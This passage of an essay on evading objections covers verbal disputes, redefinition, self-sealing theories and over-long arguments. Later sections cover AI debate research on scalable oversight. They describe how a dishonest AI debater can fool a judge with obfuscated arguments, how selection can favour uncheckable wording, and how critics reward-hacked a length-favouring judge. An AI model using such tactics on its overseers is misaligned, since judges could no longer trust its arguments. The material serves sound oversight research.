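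The outcome also depends on who is arguing. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson really disagreed about moral responsibility when they disagreed about free will, but J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may have agreed about responsibility and differed over what "free will" means. A politician who adopted the modest sense of free will and stopped calling for retribution would have conceded something, and the judge would have no reason to object.

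### Other accounts of verbal disputes

Philosophers mostly agree about simple cases, such as Knoll's example of two people who seem to disagree only because they use "billion" differently, but not about what such cases have in common. Some of their accounts suggest ways to improve the test.

Carrie Jenkins holds that a sincere dispute is merely verbal when the parties don't disagree about its subject matter and only appear to because they use language differently. Miller (2022), in *Merely verbal disputes and common ground*, builds on this account but objects that it gives no principled way to identify the subject matter. In Miller's example, based on a real conversation, one person says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6 per cent of the vote, and another says it was 69.8 per cent. Both are right, because one means the Alaskan primary and the other the Hawaiian one.

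Miller proposes to replace subject matter with common ground, which is what the speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. Both speakers in the pub accept both results, but neither realizes that the other is stating one of them. The example also shows that a claim can move without any word changing definition. An arguer could use "everyone" for all human beings in one paragraph and for all customers in the next. So in the second step the judge should also spell out phrases whose reference depends on context.

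Brendan Balcerak Jackson holds that a dispute is verbal when the parties aren't giving conflicting answers to any question under discussion. This suggests asking which question the arguer's sentence answers. The fundraiser's sentence first answered whether people ever act for someone else's benefit. After the objection, it answered only whether people do what they most want. But Kocurek notes that it is hard to say what counts as a genuine topic. The fundraiser could say that he has been answering "Is everyone self-interested?" all along, so the judge has to remove "self-interested" from the question as well.

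Vermeulen, in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that Chalmers and others miss some philosophical cases by concentrating on the meaning of the disputed sentence. Vermeulen explains verbal disputes by speaker's meaning, or what a person means by a sentence on a particular occasion. This fits definitional retreats well, since the fundraiser's new sense of "self-interest" doesn't have to be standard English. But the judge then has to find out what the arguer meant, and it is doubtful that a language model has a definite intention behind every word. Elimination is more practical here because the judge can apply it to the text and the conclusions drawn from it.

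There may be no fully satisfactory account of what separates verbal disputes from genuine ones. *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) sets out four plausible principles for telling them apart and shows that the principles are incompatible. Kocurek argues in *Modeling Metadisputes* that whether a dispute is verbal can itself be a matter of interpretation. Suppose one philosopher says that tables exist and another says that only particles do. We could interpret them as meaning the same thing by "exist" but having different beliefs, or as having the same beliefs but meaning different things by "exist". The sentences they accept may fit either interpretation.

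A judge may likewise be unable to tell whether an arguer has changed a belief or a meaning. Often this won't matter. In either case, if the original conclusion doesn't follow from what the arguer now claims, the arguer should withdraw it or find another argument for it.

### Where the test breaks down

Some words may have no neutral restatement. If a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about whether an act was right, and we ban "right", they will ask whether the agent ought to have done it. If we ban every moral word, they may agree about all the nonmoral facts and still disagree about the act. Chalmers thinks their disagreement is real, not verbal, but they no longer have the words to state it. He calls a concept bedrock if we can't clarify disputes about it in more basic terms. Consciousness is another of his candidates, since two people could agree about everything a mouse's brain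 and body do but disagree about whether it has experiences.

With a bedrock word, the judge can't carry out the second step or rely on the third. Someone who used to say that only humans are conscious, and now says that flies are too, may have changed their mind without changing what they mean by the word. An arguer could exploit this by declaring an awkward word bedrock. Chalmers thinks such a declaration is rarely plausible. For example, if two people agree about everything else concerning a vehicle, they can't substantively disagree about whether it is a car. But he admits he has no foolproof way to identify bedrock concepts, and philosophers disagree about which ones qualify.

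More often, the judge can restate the claim, but the restatement is also ambiguous. When the judge replaces "self-interest" with "own benefit", the fundraiser can reply that the soldier did benefit, because getting what one wants is a benefit. Chalmers's remedy is to repeat the procedure, so the judge bans "benefit" and asks whether the soldier expected to be happier, richer or healthier. The fundraiser can also redefine "reward" as anything a donor wants, including a meal for someone else's child. His advice to offer rewards then follows from his new claim, but the advice no longer gives charities a reason to stop appealing to conscience.

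Chalmers also proposed a way to detect a change of meaning without a restatement. Heck, in *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, explains it in terms of probability. Let cr₁(S | E) be a person's confidence in sentence S on the supposition that E is true, before they learn whether it is. Let cr₂(S) be their confidence in S after learning E and nothing else. If the person is rational and still means the same thing by S, cr₂(S) should equal cr₁(S | E).

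Suppose the fundraiser, if asked to assume that a soldier had died purely to save his friends, would have given his claim a probability of 0.05. He then learns of such a soldier and gives the same sentence 0.95. Either he has reasoned badly or he has changed what the sentence means. It is usually too late to find out what a person would have said beforehand, but a judge can put the case to a fresh copy of a language model that hasn't seen the objection.

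Heck objects that this method can miss a change. Someone might accept "All bachelors are unmarried" but be disposed to reject it on learning that everyone else uses "bachelor" for any man without a sexually exclusive relationship. They then learn this, reject the sentence and adopt the common meaning. Their confidence has changed exactly as they would have expected, so the method detects no change of meaning. Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, objects that the method can also indicate a change of meaning that hasn't happened. Experience can alter how people apply concepts such as causation or responsibility, in ways they couldn't have worked out beforehand, without altering the concepts' content.

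A generator selected for survival might learn to pass in the way Heck describes. If it learns to consistently interpret its words in whatever way protects them, a fresh copy will immediately classify the soldier's act as self-interested, and the judge will find no difference between the copy and the original. The last step of the before-and-after test would still expose the problem, because the advice about rewards depends on the bold sense.

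Selection could also defeat a test that uses a fixed list of cases. Suppose two senses of a word give different verdicts on one case in 20. A judge who tries 10 cases at random has about a 60 per cent chance of missing the difference, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. With 50 cases the chance falls to about 8 per cent. But if the judge uses the same 50 cases every time, drafts whose words change meaning only on other cases will keep surviving. A better test would use new cases for each argument, starting with those that matter to its conclusion.

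It is unclear how well a language model could judge this test. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* studied supplied word meanings and *Who Flips?* studied changed answers, but neither measured whether a model notices when someone else changes a word's meaning. Researchers could test this by giving models pairs of replies to the same objection, only one of which changes the key word's meaning. The models would then have to identify that reply and the conclusion it no longer supports.

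### When a new meaning is an improvement

Some changes of meaning are deliberate. Rudolf Carnap thought philosophers should often seek them through explication, which means replacing a familiar concept with a more precise and fruitful one. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this changes the subject, because someone puzzled by an everyday concept gets no answer from a different concept designed for science. According to *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*, philosophers have generally accepted that revised definitions change the subject, and have argued only about whether and when to recommend the change. Those who recommend such changes call their work conceptual engineering.

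The history of calculus contains a good reply to Strawson. To find the slope of the curve y = x², early users of calculus increased x by a small amount h and divided the change in y by h:

((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

Early users of calculus found the slope of x² by dividing (x + h)² − x² by h, which gives 2x + h, and then dropping the h to get 2x. In 1734 George Berkeley objected that h can't be something other than zero when we divide by it and then zero when we drop it. Nineteenth-century mathematicians answered him by defining the slope as a limit. An expression has the limit L as h approaches 0 if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the expression is within ε of L whenever 0 < |h| < δ. Here 2x + h is within ε of 2x whenever 0 < |h| < ε, so the limit is 2x, and h never has to be zero.

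Like the fundraiser, the mathematicians answered an objection by redefining a key term, but their old conclusion still followed. Chalmers counts the analysis of limits as substantive progress because the concept has so many roles, such as defining derivatives and continuous functions. He suggests that we ask what we want X to do and then look for something that can do it, instead of asking what X really is. The fundraiser needed a sense of "self-interest" that would explain why donors require rewards, but his new definition can't explain that.

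Sometimes people change a word's meaning knowing that they will have to give up an old conclusion. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" so that a planet must be much larger than anything else in its orbital neighbourhood. Kocurek explains that astronomers expected to find dozens more objects like Pluto and didn't want to count them all as planets. "Pluto is a planet" became false under the new definition, and the astronomers said so. Strawson's complaint has little force here, because nobody presented the new definition as a discovery about what "planet" had always meant.

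Sally Haslanger's more controversial proposal is, roughly, that to be a woman is to be socially subordinated on the basis of bodily features that people take to be female. This makes "All women are oppressed" nearly true by definition, so nobody could refute it by pointing to a woman whom society treats as an equal. Someone who adopted the definition in response to that counterexample, and then cited the sentence as a finding about everyone we ordinarily call women, would be using an immunizing stratagem. But Haslanger proposed her definition openly, as a tool for criticizing injustice, so her critics can argue about whether it is a good one.

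## Formulations that no objection can count against

The before-and-after test works only on claims that change. Suppose someone claims from the start that everyone always acts from self-interest, and that the selfish motive is often unconscious. A critic brings up a soldier who threw himself on a grenade. The arguer replies that the soldier wanted something for himself but didn't know it. "Self-interest" still means one's own benefit and "everyone" still means everyone, so a judge who compares the claim before and after the objection will find no difference.

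This claim also keeps its full strength, which it would have lost if the arguer had fallen back on a comment about the evidence. It is false if even one person has ever died purely for someone else's sake. But no evidence a critic could produce, whether the soldier's letters, his last words or a lifetime of kindness, would show that this had happened.

### Defences added and defences built in

In a chapter of *Here be Dragons* based on a paper he wrote with Johan Braeckman, Boudry (2011) sorts such protections into two groups. An immunizing strategy, in their narrow sense, is an argument that defenders bring in from outside a belief system to protect it. An epistemic defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the system's own structure. An astrologer who makes vague predictions to avoid being caught out is using a strategy, because nothing in astrology requires vagueness. In Freud's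 theory, people repress shameful wishes and so will resist hearing about them. This expectation of resistance is a defence mechanism because it follows from the theory itself.

Boudry and Braeckman describe five types of protection against objections, which they found in pseudoscience, religion, magic and some philosophy. In one type, the moving target, believers may reinterpret a prediction after it fails. The movement that became the Jehovah's Witnesses expected Christ to return in 1873–74, and when nobody saw him, its members concluded that he had come as an invisible spirit. The motte-and-bailey is also a moving target.

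Another type of formulation relies on a cause that people can infer only from its effects. A water diviner who was asked why he left the failures out of his success rate answered that his powers weren't working on those occasions, and he was counting only the times when he was divining, not guessing.

Conspiracy thinking turns missing or contrary evidence into support. David Jacobs, a history professor who believes that aliens abduct people, explains the thin evidence by saying they cloud their victims' memories and alter what witnesses perceive. Believers can also change the rules of debate. Some practitioners of alternative medicine say that every patient is radically unique, which would make it pointless to compare a treated group with an untreated one. Others add invisible escape clauses, such as the suggestion that nobody has caught Bigfoot because it slips into another dimension.

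Boudry admits that the two groups are often hard to tell apart. An excuse that believers invent to explain one failure may later become part of the doctrine, and nobody has the authority to say where a theory like parapsychology ends and its defenders' excuses begin. The difference still matters to a judge, because comparing versions of an argument reveals a defence added after an objection but not one that was built in from the start.

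### The motive nobody can see

Freud held that everyone who judges psychoanalysis has repressed wishes, and that their resistance to it is disguised as intellectual objections. Boudry points out that if Freud was right about the mind, we should expect some objections of this kind, so Freud's reply is more than rhetoric. A defender of universal self-interest can similarly say that people like to think well of themselves, so they hide their selfish motives, above all from themselves.

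A critic now says that the soldier can't have wanted glory, since he had no time to think about it. The arguer suggests that he was avoiding the guilt of surviving. The critic replies that he had no time to think about guilt either, and the arguer says that the motive was unconscious. Finally, the critic says that she once gave a kidney to a stranger and wanted nothing in return. The arguer says that she needs to believe that, and that her indignation shows how much she has to hide.

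This last reply, which treats denial as proof, is a mistake in probability. Evidence supports a theory only if the evidence is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. If everyone were selfish and hid it, perhaps 90 per cent of people would deny being selfish. But if the theory were false, plenty of people would truthfully deny being selfish, and there is no reason to expect fewer denials. The arguer can fairly say that her denial doesn't refute his theory, but he can't count it as support.

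Someone who argues that people are selfish can't rationally count every answer in his favour. A rational person's current confidence in a theory equals the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose the arguer is 60 per cent confident, expects nine people in ten to deny being selfish and the rest to admit it, and would become 65 per cent confident after a denial. An admission would then have to reduce his confidence to 15 per cent, since 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.60, but people who treat denials as proof of selfishness don't treat admissions as strong evidence against it.

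### How such beliefs last without a plan

Boudry argues that replies like these need not be cunning, even if they look it. When a doomsday prophecy fails, committed members of the cult try out explanations, and the others adopt the one that satisfies them. A group that finds no such explanation is more likely to fall apart, and can then no longer be observed. Similarly, psychics who accept a fair test tend to fail in public, while those who happened to pick up a reason for refusing tests, and sincerely believe it, can keep working.

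The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can construct a justification for them. A doctrine that supplies its own justifications is therefore easier to keep. Even a slight advantage could matter. If a protected version of a belief starts as 1 per cent of all versions and spreads 2 per cent faster than the others at each retelling, it will make up over 99 per cent of them after 500 retellings.

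Boudry supports this account mostly with case histories of beliefs that lasted, so we can't tell from them how many equally well-protected beliefs disappeared. He also notes that too many defences can make a doctrine cumbersome and hard to pass on. The mechanism is still plausible, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

The Austrian philosopher Ernst Topitsch had already made a similar point about philosophy. In a 1960 essay he wrote about *Leerformeln*, or empty formulas, which sound weighty but have no definite content. A standard example is the principle that justice means giving each person their due. A slave-owner and an abolitionist can both accept it, because it leaves open what anyone is due. The claim about unconscious motives at least excludes something, even if nobody can check it, whereas this principle by itself excludes no social arrangement at all. Topitsch thought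 such formulas had passed for deep insights over the centuries because they were empty.

Which beliefs last depends on how they are selected. Boudry, Blancke and Pigliucci (2014), in *What makes weird beliefs thrive?*, point out that scientists are as attached to their own ideas as anyone else, but their colleagues are happy to test those ideas severely, so evidence strongly influences which ideas survive in science. A pseudoscience can survive without being true, because it mainly has to appeal to people and look scientific.

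Selection could favour uncheckable wording in a generator's drafts, just as it can favour ambiguous wording. If the judge considers only whether an objection succeeded, a draft with the claim "some selfish motive was at work" has an advantage over one with the claim "the soldier was afraid of guilt", because the claim about guilt could turn out to be false.

### False and irrefutable

A judge who rejected every claim that no observation could refute would reject most of philosophy, including claims about whether the future is already fixed. In "On the Status of Science and of Metaphysics", a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) listed five philosophical theories that he considered both false and irrefutable, among them determinism and the idealist thesis "The world is my dream".

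An irrefutable theory need not be true. Determinism and indeterminism are both irrefutable, and they can't both be true. Popper also gave the example of the claim that some Latin formula cures all diseases if pronounced in the proper manner. Nobody could try every formula in every manner, so no number of failures would refute the claim. We can still reasonably believe it is false, because everything we know about diseases counts against it.

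Kant's determinism has the same logical form. It implies that some true description of a person's present state, together with the laws of nature, would let us predict everything that person will do. That description may exist even if we fail to find it. The claim about self-interest says that every act has a selfish motive. A critic can rule out the desire for glory, the wish to avoid guilt and the hope of heaven, but can never be sure that no other selfish motive remains.

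Popper argued that critics can still assess an irrefutable theory, because a theory is reasonable only as an attempt to solve some problem. They can ask whether it solves the problem or only shifts it, whether it does better than its rivals, whether it is simple and fruitful, and whether it contradicts theories that we need for other purposes. On Popper's reading, Hume became an idealist reluctantly, because he assumed that all knowledge reduces to sense impressions and associations between memories. A critic who has a better account of how people learn can reject that assumption and, with it, Hume's reason for idealism.

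The theory of hidden selfish motives does badly by this standard. It is supposed to explain why people act as they do, but if one soldier covers the grenade and another dives into a ditch, attributing both acts to self-interest doesn't explain the difference. The arguer could add that the first soldier was more afraid of guilt, but it is hard to see why someone who cares only about himself would feel so guilty about his friends' deaths. The rival view, that people care about themselves and also, to varying degrees, about others, accounts for both soldiers without assuming a secret motive behind every kindness.

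Popper's method is less decisive than he makes it sound. Showing that Hume had a bad reason for idealism doesn't show that idealism is false, which Popper said he was convinced it was. Philosophers also disagree about which problems a theory ought to solve. But the method gives critics a way to make progress when they can't find a counterexample, if the judge is willing to compare theories and not just rule on objections one at a time.

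### A quarrel over rationalism

Popper's school argued for decades about whether one of its doctrines was immune to criticism. The dispute grew out of irrationalists' old taunt that rationalists, who ask people to give reasons for their beliefs, trust reasons as a matter of faith. Lam (2007), in *A Justification For Popper's Non-Justificationism*, explains why the taunt has some force. A rationalist may say that we should discard any assumption that neither argument nor experience can support, but then the rationalist should also discard that principle, because neither can support it.

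Popper conceded that rationalism starts from a faith in reason. According to Hauptli's *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism* (1991), W. W. Bartley thought that such concessions encouraged fideism, the practice of resting beliefs on faith. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley proposed comprehensively critical rationalism, which he later called pancritical rationalism. Rationalists of this kind don't try to justify their beliefs. They keep all of them open to criticism, including their belief in criticism, and never end an argument by appealing to faith. They could be argued out of their rationalism, which Bartley compared to a democracy voting to abolish itself.

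John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's, attacked Bartley's position in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism* (1969) and later papers. He complained, in essence, that no criticism could count against it. A failed criticism left the position standing, and a successful one showed that the position was open to criticism, as Bartley had said.

John Post later turned the complaint into a paradox, which The Popperian Podcast (2025) quotes from the second edition of Bartley's book. Let A be the thesis that every position a rationalist holds is open to criticism, and let B be the thesis that A is open to criticism. The argument then goes roughly like this:

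1. A implies B, because A is one of the positions that the rationalist holds.
2. So any argument that B is false is also an argument that A is false.
3. But an argument that A is false is a criticism of A, and so shows that A is open to criticism, which is what B says.
4. So every criticism of B supports B, which means that nobody can criticize B.
5. The rationalist also holds B, so A is false.

Bartley and David Miller both replied, but *A Pancritical Paradox?* (2011) found neither reply satisfying. Whether the paradox holds depends largely on what counts as a criticism. If any argument against a thesis counts, however bad, then B is as easy to criticize as anything else, and step 4 fails. If only a sound disproof counts, A means that every position a rationalist holds can be soundly disproved, which Bartley never believed. He meant only that a good argument might turn up against any given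 position. Philosophers still dispute whether that version escapes the paradox, and *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora 2024) responds to a recent attempt to show that it does.

Watkins's complaint is easier to answer. If somebody refuted A, Bartley would lose the argument, even though he had said this could happen. Freud's theory allows its defenders to treat an objection as a symptom, and so as a reason to keep the theory, whereas Bartley's requires them to give the theory up if the objection is good.

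Hauptli raises a different difficulty for Bartley's rationalists, who should accept every criticism provisionally. If they accept a successful criticism of their rationalism, they give up the policy of treating criticisms as provisional, so they can't accept that criticism provisionally. The conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because people who abandon a policy of reconsidering everything can still reconsider one argument.

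Critics can also compare the doctrine with its rivals, as Popper recommended. Diller argues in *Pancritical rationalism* that the doctrine is inferior to Popper's original version. That argument doesn't depend on whether Post's paradox is sound, so the doctrine as a whole is hardly immune to criticism.

### Why "self-sealing" is a poor reason to stop reading

A critic who calls a theory immune to criticism may also be avoiding an argument. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with conspiracy theories. Many writers dismiss these as "self-sealing", because believers can treat any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Philosophers called particularists reply that we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Real conspirators do destroy records and lie. In 1999 Brian Keeley pointed out that people who insisted strictly on falsifiability would have given up too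 early on the conspiracies behind Watergate and Iran-Contra.

"Self-sealing" also has several meanings. It may mean only that believers resist contrary evidence to some extent, as scientists do. It may mean that a determined defender could always find an excuse, but the Duhem–Quine thesis implies that this is true of any theory. Or it may mean that believers would accept any excuse, however far-fetched. Only this last meaning makes them clearly irrational, and critics have supported that charge mostly with anecdotes. There is some evidence against it. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with an AI system that presented evidence against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in the theory by about 20 per cent.

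The particularists seem right about this, and their view still leaves critics an objection. Each institution that a believer adds to a cover-up makes the whole story less probable, and a critic can point this out without mentioning falsifiability. If four institutions each had a one in five chance of taking part, and decided independently, the chance that all four did would be 1 in 625.

People are often wrong about why they do things, so a judge shouldn't dismiss a proposed motive merely because it is unconscious. The judge should ask whether the arguer will say which motive it is. For example, an arguer might claim that people help others only to relieve their own distress at watching them suffer. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this claim by having students watch a young woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. Some students could soon stop watching,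 while others expected to see the whole session. All of them could offer to take her place.

If the students had only wanted to relieve their own distress, those who could soon stop watching should mostly have done so. Most of those who felt little sympathy did stop. But most of those who felt strong sympathy offered to take the shocks, even when they could soon have stopped watching. A defender of universal self-interest can still propose another motive, such as fear of guilt, and Batson went on to test several such motives.

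## Arguments too long or complex to rebut

An argument can also survive because nobody finds the flaw in it. Each of its claims may be clear and easy to test, but there may be too many to check. The three-hundred-page theory of motivation meant to explain the soldier on the grenade has forty theses. A critic with one afternoon can examine only a few of them, and may find nothing wrong with those.

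### Ten checks in two hundred steps

Suppose an argument has 200 steps, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is false. A critic who checks ten steps at random has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the false one. The other 95 per cent of the time the critic finds nothing, just as they would if the argument were sound. If we initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to have one false step, ten clean checks should raise our confidence that it is sound from 50 per cent to about 51, since 1/(1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51. The critic would have to check 190 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the false one.

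The chance that random checks find a false step depends on how many there are. If 20 of the 200 steps were false, ten random checks would find at least one about 66 per cent of the time. Random checking works well for arguments that fail only when many steps are false, but badly for those that a single false step can ruin.

This gives long arguments an advantage under selection. Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of 20-step and 200-step arguments, each with one false step, and a critic checks ten random steps of each. Half of the short arguments survive, compared with 95 per cent of the long ones. After five rounds, about 3 per cent of the short arguments and 77 per cent of the long ones remain. Longer arguments usually contain more mistakes, which would narrow the gap, but the generator's arguments could still grow longer.

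If a critic can say which half of a 200-step argument contains the false step, then which half of that half, and so on, eight choices are enough to find it, because 2⁸ = 256 is more than 200. Researchers who study debate between AI systems hope to use this kind of narrowing so that a human judge has to assess only the last small claim. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, with ideal debaters, the number of bits of the transcript the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. The main difficulty is therefore that the critic has to know which half to choose, rather than the judge's time.

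### Knowing that there is a flaw but not where

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that critics often can't choose which part of an argument to attack. Their team had found ways to deal with evasion and ambiguity in its debates about physics, but had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but the argument is so large and has so few flaws that neither can find one.

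Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, of the kind used to protect encrypted messages. We can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. Those are easy to find by trial and error, but no publicly known method could find the factors of RSA-2048 in a practical amount of time on existing computers.

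A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. To support this, the debater picks a number X and asserts that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but can't say which. Anyone who could always identify a false one could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest one, who has to rely on a proof that the test for primes works. That proof also has many steps, and the dishonest debater can say that one must be wrong without saying which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who insists that it contains an error. Each step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

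Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in a proof about primes is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. If the proof contained a mistake, somebody would probably have found it, but nobody would expect to find the factors even though they exist. The failure to find a flaw is therefore good evidence for the proof but almost no evidence for the claim about factors.

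For the physics questions, though, they saw no such difference. As far as they could tell, every question they had been studying had a wrong answer that could be defended with an argument a judge couldn't tell from an honest one. They considered treating length as a warning sign, but the honest arguments were long too. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side. Even that wouldn't be enough for a very long argument, because someone who is 99 per cent sure of each of 200 independent steps should be only about 13 per cent sure that all of them are true.

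Honest arguments get this long because experts don't usually reach their conclusions by steps that a layperson could follow. A physicist may see the answer to a problem almost at once, thanks to concepts that took years to learn, and then need dozens of steps to justify it to someone who hasn't learned those concepts. So a judge can't assume that debaters are dishonest just because their arguments don't match the way they reached their beliefs.

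Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short enough or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. They didn't measure how often obfuscated arguments arise, and such arguments may be hard to produce outside the questions they tried.

### A critic who only has to estimate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover takes the generator's role and an estimator takes the critic's:

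1. The prover splits the disputed claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator says how probable each subclaim is.
3. The prover picks a subclaim that she thinks the estimator has misjudged, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the judge compares the estimator's new probabilities with the probability he gave in the previous round. The prover gains if they are inconsistent in the direction she predicted and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover can make up for earlier losses once the estimator's errors are revealed.

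Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it doesn't contain the smaller prime factor. The estimator doesn't know which range contains it, so he gives each claim a 90 per cent probability of being true. He also says that exactly one of the ten claims is false, which makes the prover's conclusion certainly wrong. She can challenge one of his estimates as too low, but she doesn't know which claim is false either. If a person could then settle whether the challenged claim is true, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

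*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works under certain conditions. An honest prover can expect a positive score against any estimator if she can answer all her subclaims and her argument is stable (explained below). For any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps her average score roughly proportional to how often her answers are true, even if her arguments are obfuscated. A prover who wants a high score should therefore answer truthfully.

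The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so a particular false answer may still get through. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure for constructing it requires knowing the right answers, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator. The guarantee also requires the prover and estimator to have similar abilities. In a reply to a reader, Irving accepted that a much stronger or very different prover might steer the debate in ways the estimator couldn't defend against.

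### Arguments that one mistake can overturn

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, suppose each part is changed from its true answer with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The smallest such ρ measures how sensitive the argument is.

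A 200-step argument in which every step must hold has a ρ of 200. If we make one random step false, each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of being the false one, but the conclusion fails every time. An argument from a clear majority of the evidence is much less sensitive (see table).

| What supports the conclusion | What it takes to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, all of which must be true | One false step | 200 |
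| A majority of 99 papers, with 50 in favour | One bad paper | 50 |
| A majority of 99 papers, with 66 in favour | 17 bad papers | About 4 |
| Ten counterexamples, any one of which is enough | Ten bad counterexamples | 1 |

Without stability, an estimator could defeat a true argument. If the argument has 200 true steps, he could give each a probability of 99.5 per cent and insist that exactly one is false. An honest prover could then show only that each estimate was half a percentage point too low. An honest estimator would make much the same claim about an obfuscated argument, so the protocol can't tell the two cases apart and rejects both.

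The first proof, in the 2025 preprint, was itself flawed because it defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive, in which case its author loses, or pick a part of it to examine. Suppose the author says that two-thirds of the papers on a question support a claim, when in fact most don't. At least a quarter of the papers said to support it must then be misreported, so a critic who picks one of them at random has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie. If that paper's claims have to be broken down in the same way, the chance falls to one in 16, and at a third level to one in 64. The critic therefore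 has to repeat the debate many times, but he never has to know where the flaw is. The protocol also makes honesty the best strategy on every question, not just on average.

They also prove a limit that applies to any such protocol. If a checker can learn whether a step is true only by having somebody judge it, then to be right about a 200-step argument at least 95 per cent of the time, the checker must have at least 180 steps judged. No rules for the debate can reduce this number. A critic can do better only by knowing enough about the subject to tell where mistakes are likely.

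### Which philosophical arguments are stable

The case against universal self-interest is very hard to rebut if it consists of several good counterexamples. A critic might cite the soldier, a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger and a man who anonymously paid off a neighbour's debts. The universal claim is false if even one of them acted unselfishly, so a defender has to explain away all three.

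Cumulative arguments can be stable too. Someone might argue that fish feel pain because of their nerves, their behaviour after injury, their response to painkillers and what they will give up to avoid a shock. If the conclusion would still be reasonable after dropping any one of these, a mistake about painkillers won't overturn it. Short deductive arguments aren't stable in this way, but they don't need to be, because a critic can examine every premise. An argument with five premises has a ρ of only 5.

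Long chains of reasoning fail the test. In his *Ethics*, Spinoza tried to derive conclusions about God, the mind and human freedom from definitions and axioms, as Euclid did in geometry, and many of his later propositions rely on a long series of earlier ones. The theory of motivation with forty theses has the same problem if it needs them all. Even if each thesis were independently 98 per cent likely, the theory would have only about a 45 per cent chance of being true. But critics of Spinoza usually start with his definition of substance and other early assumptions, because so much else depends on them, rather than choosing propositions at random. The limit proved by Li and colleagues doesn't account for this kind of knowledge about which steps matter most.

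A stable argument can still be unreliable. If ten imagined cases seem to support a theory because the same rule of thumb produces all ten verdicts, the verdicts may all be wrong together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rule is misleading, there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole argument fails, and adding ten more cases of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a claim backed by enough independent evidence has a stable argument, but they admit that people may not be able to tell whether evidence is independent. This seems especially hard to tell in philosophy.

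In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the theory but said it didn't solve her original examples. She thought the theory excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. She also conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and might have done better with several independent lines of evidence.

### Whether models can learn to debate this way

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages of text. Training barely changed the prover's behaviour. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and in the debate printed in the paper, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50 per cent. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. They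 may be right, but models this small struggled to break a claim down at all, and the debates were too shallow to test obfuscation, so the results are weak evidence about what current leading models could do.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) also gives theoretical reasons for caution. It notes that there may be a winning honest strategy that the debaters cannot learn. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would make only a few mistakes. It also shows that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more errors in what the debaters learn. Wrong verdicts are likely on philosophical questions, where even careful readers disagree about which objections succeed.

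### What to ask of the author

The simplest remedy is a length limit. If an argument has to fit into 20 steps, a critic can check every one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested limits in a related setting. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early trials without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words on critiques and rebuttals stopped this. With these limits, accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic, and it held up better as training continued.

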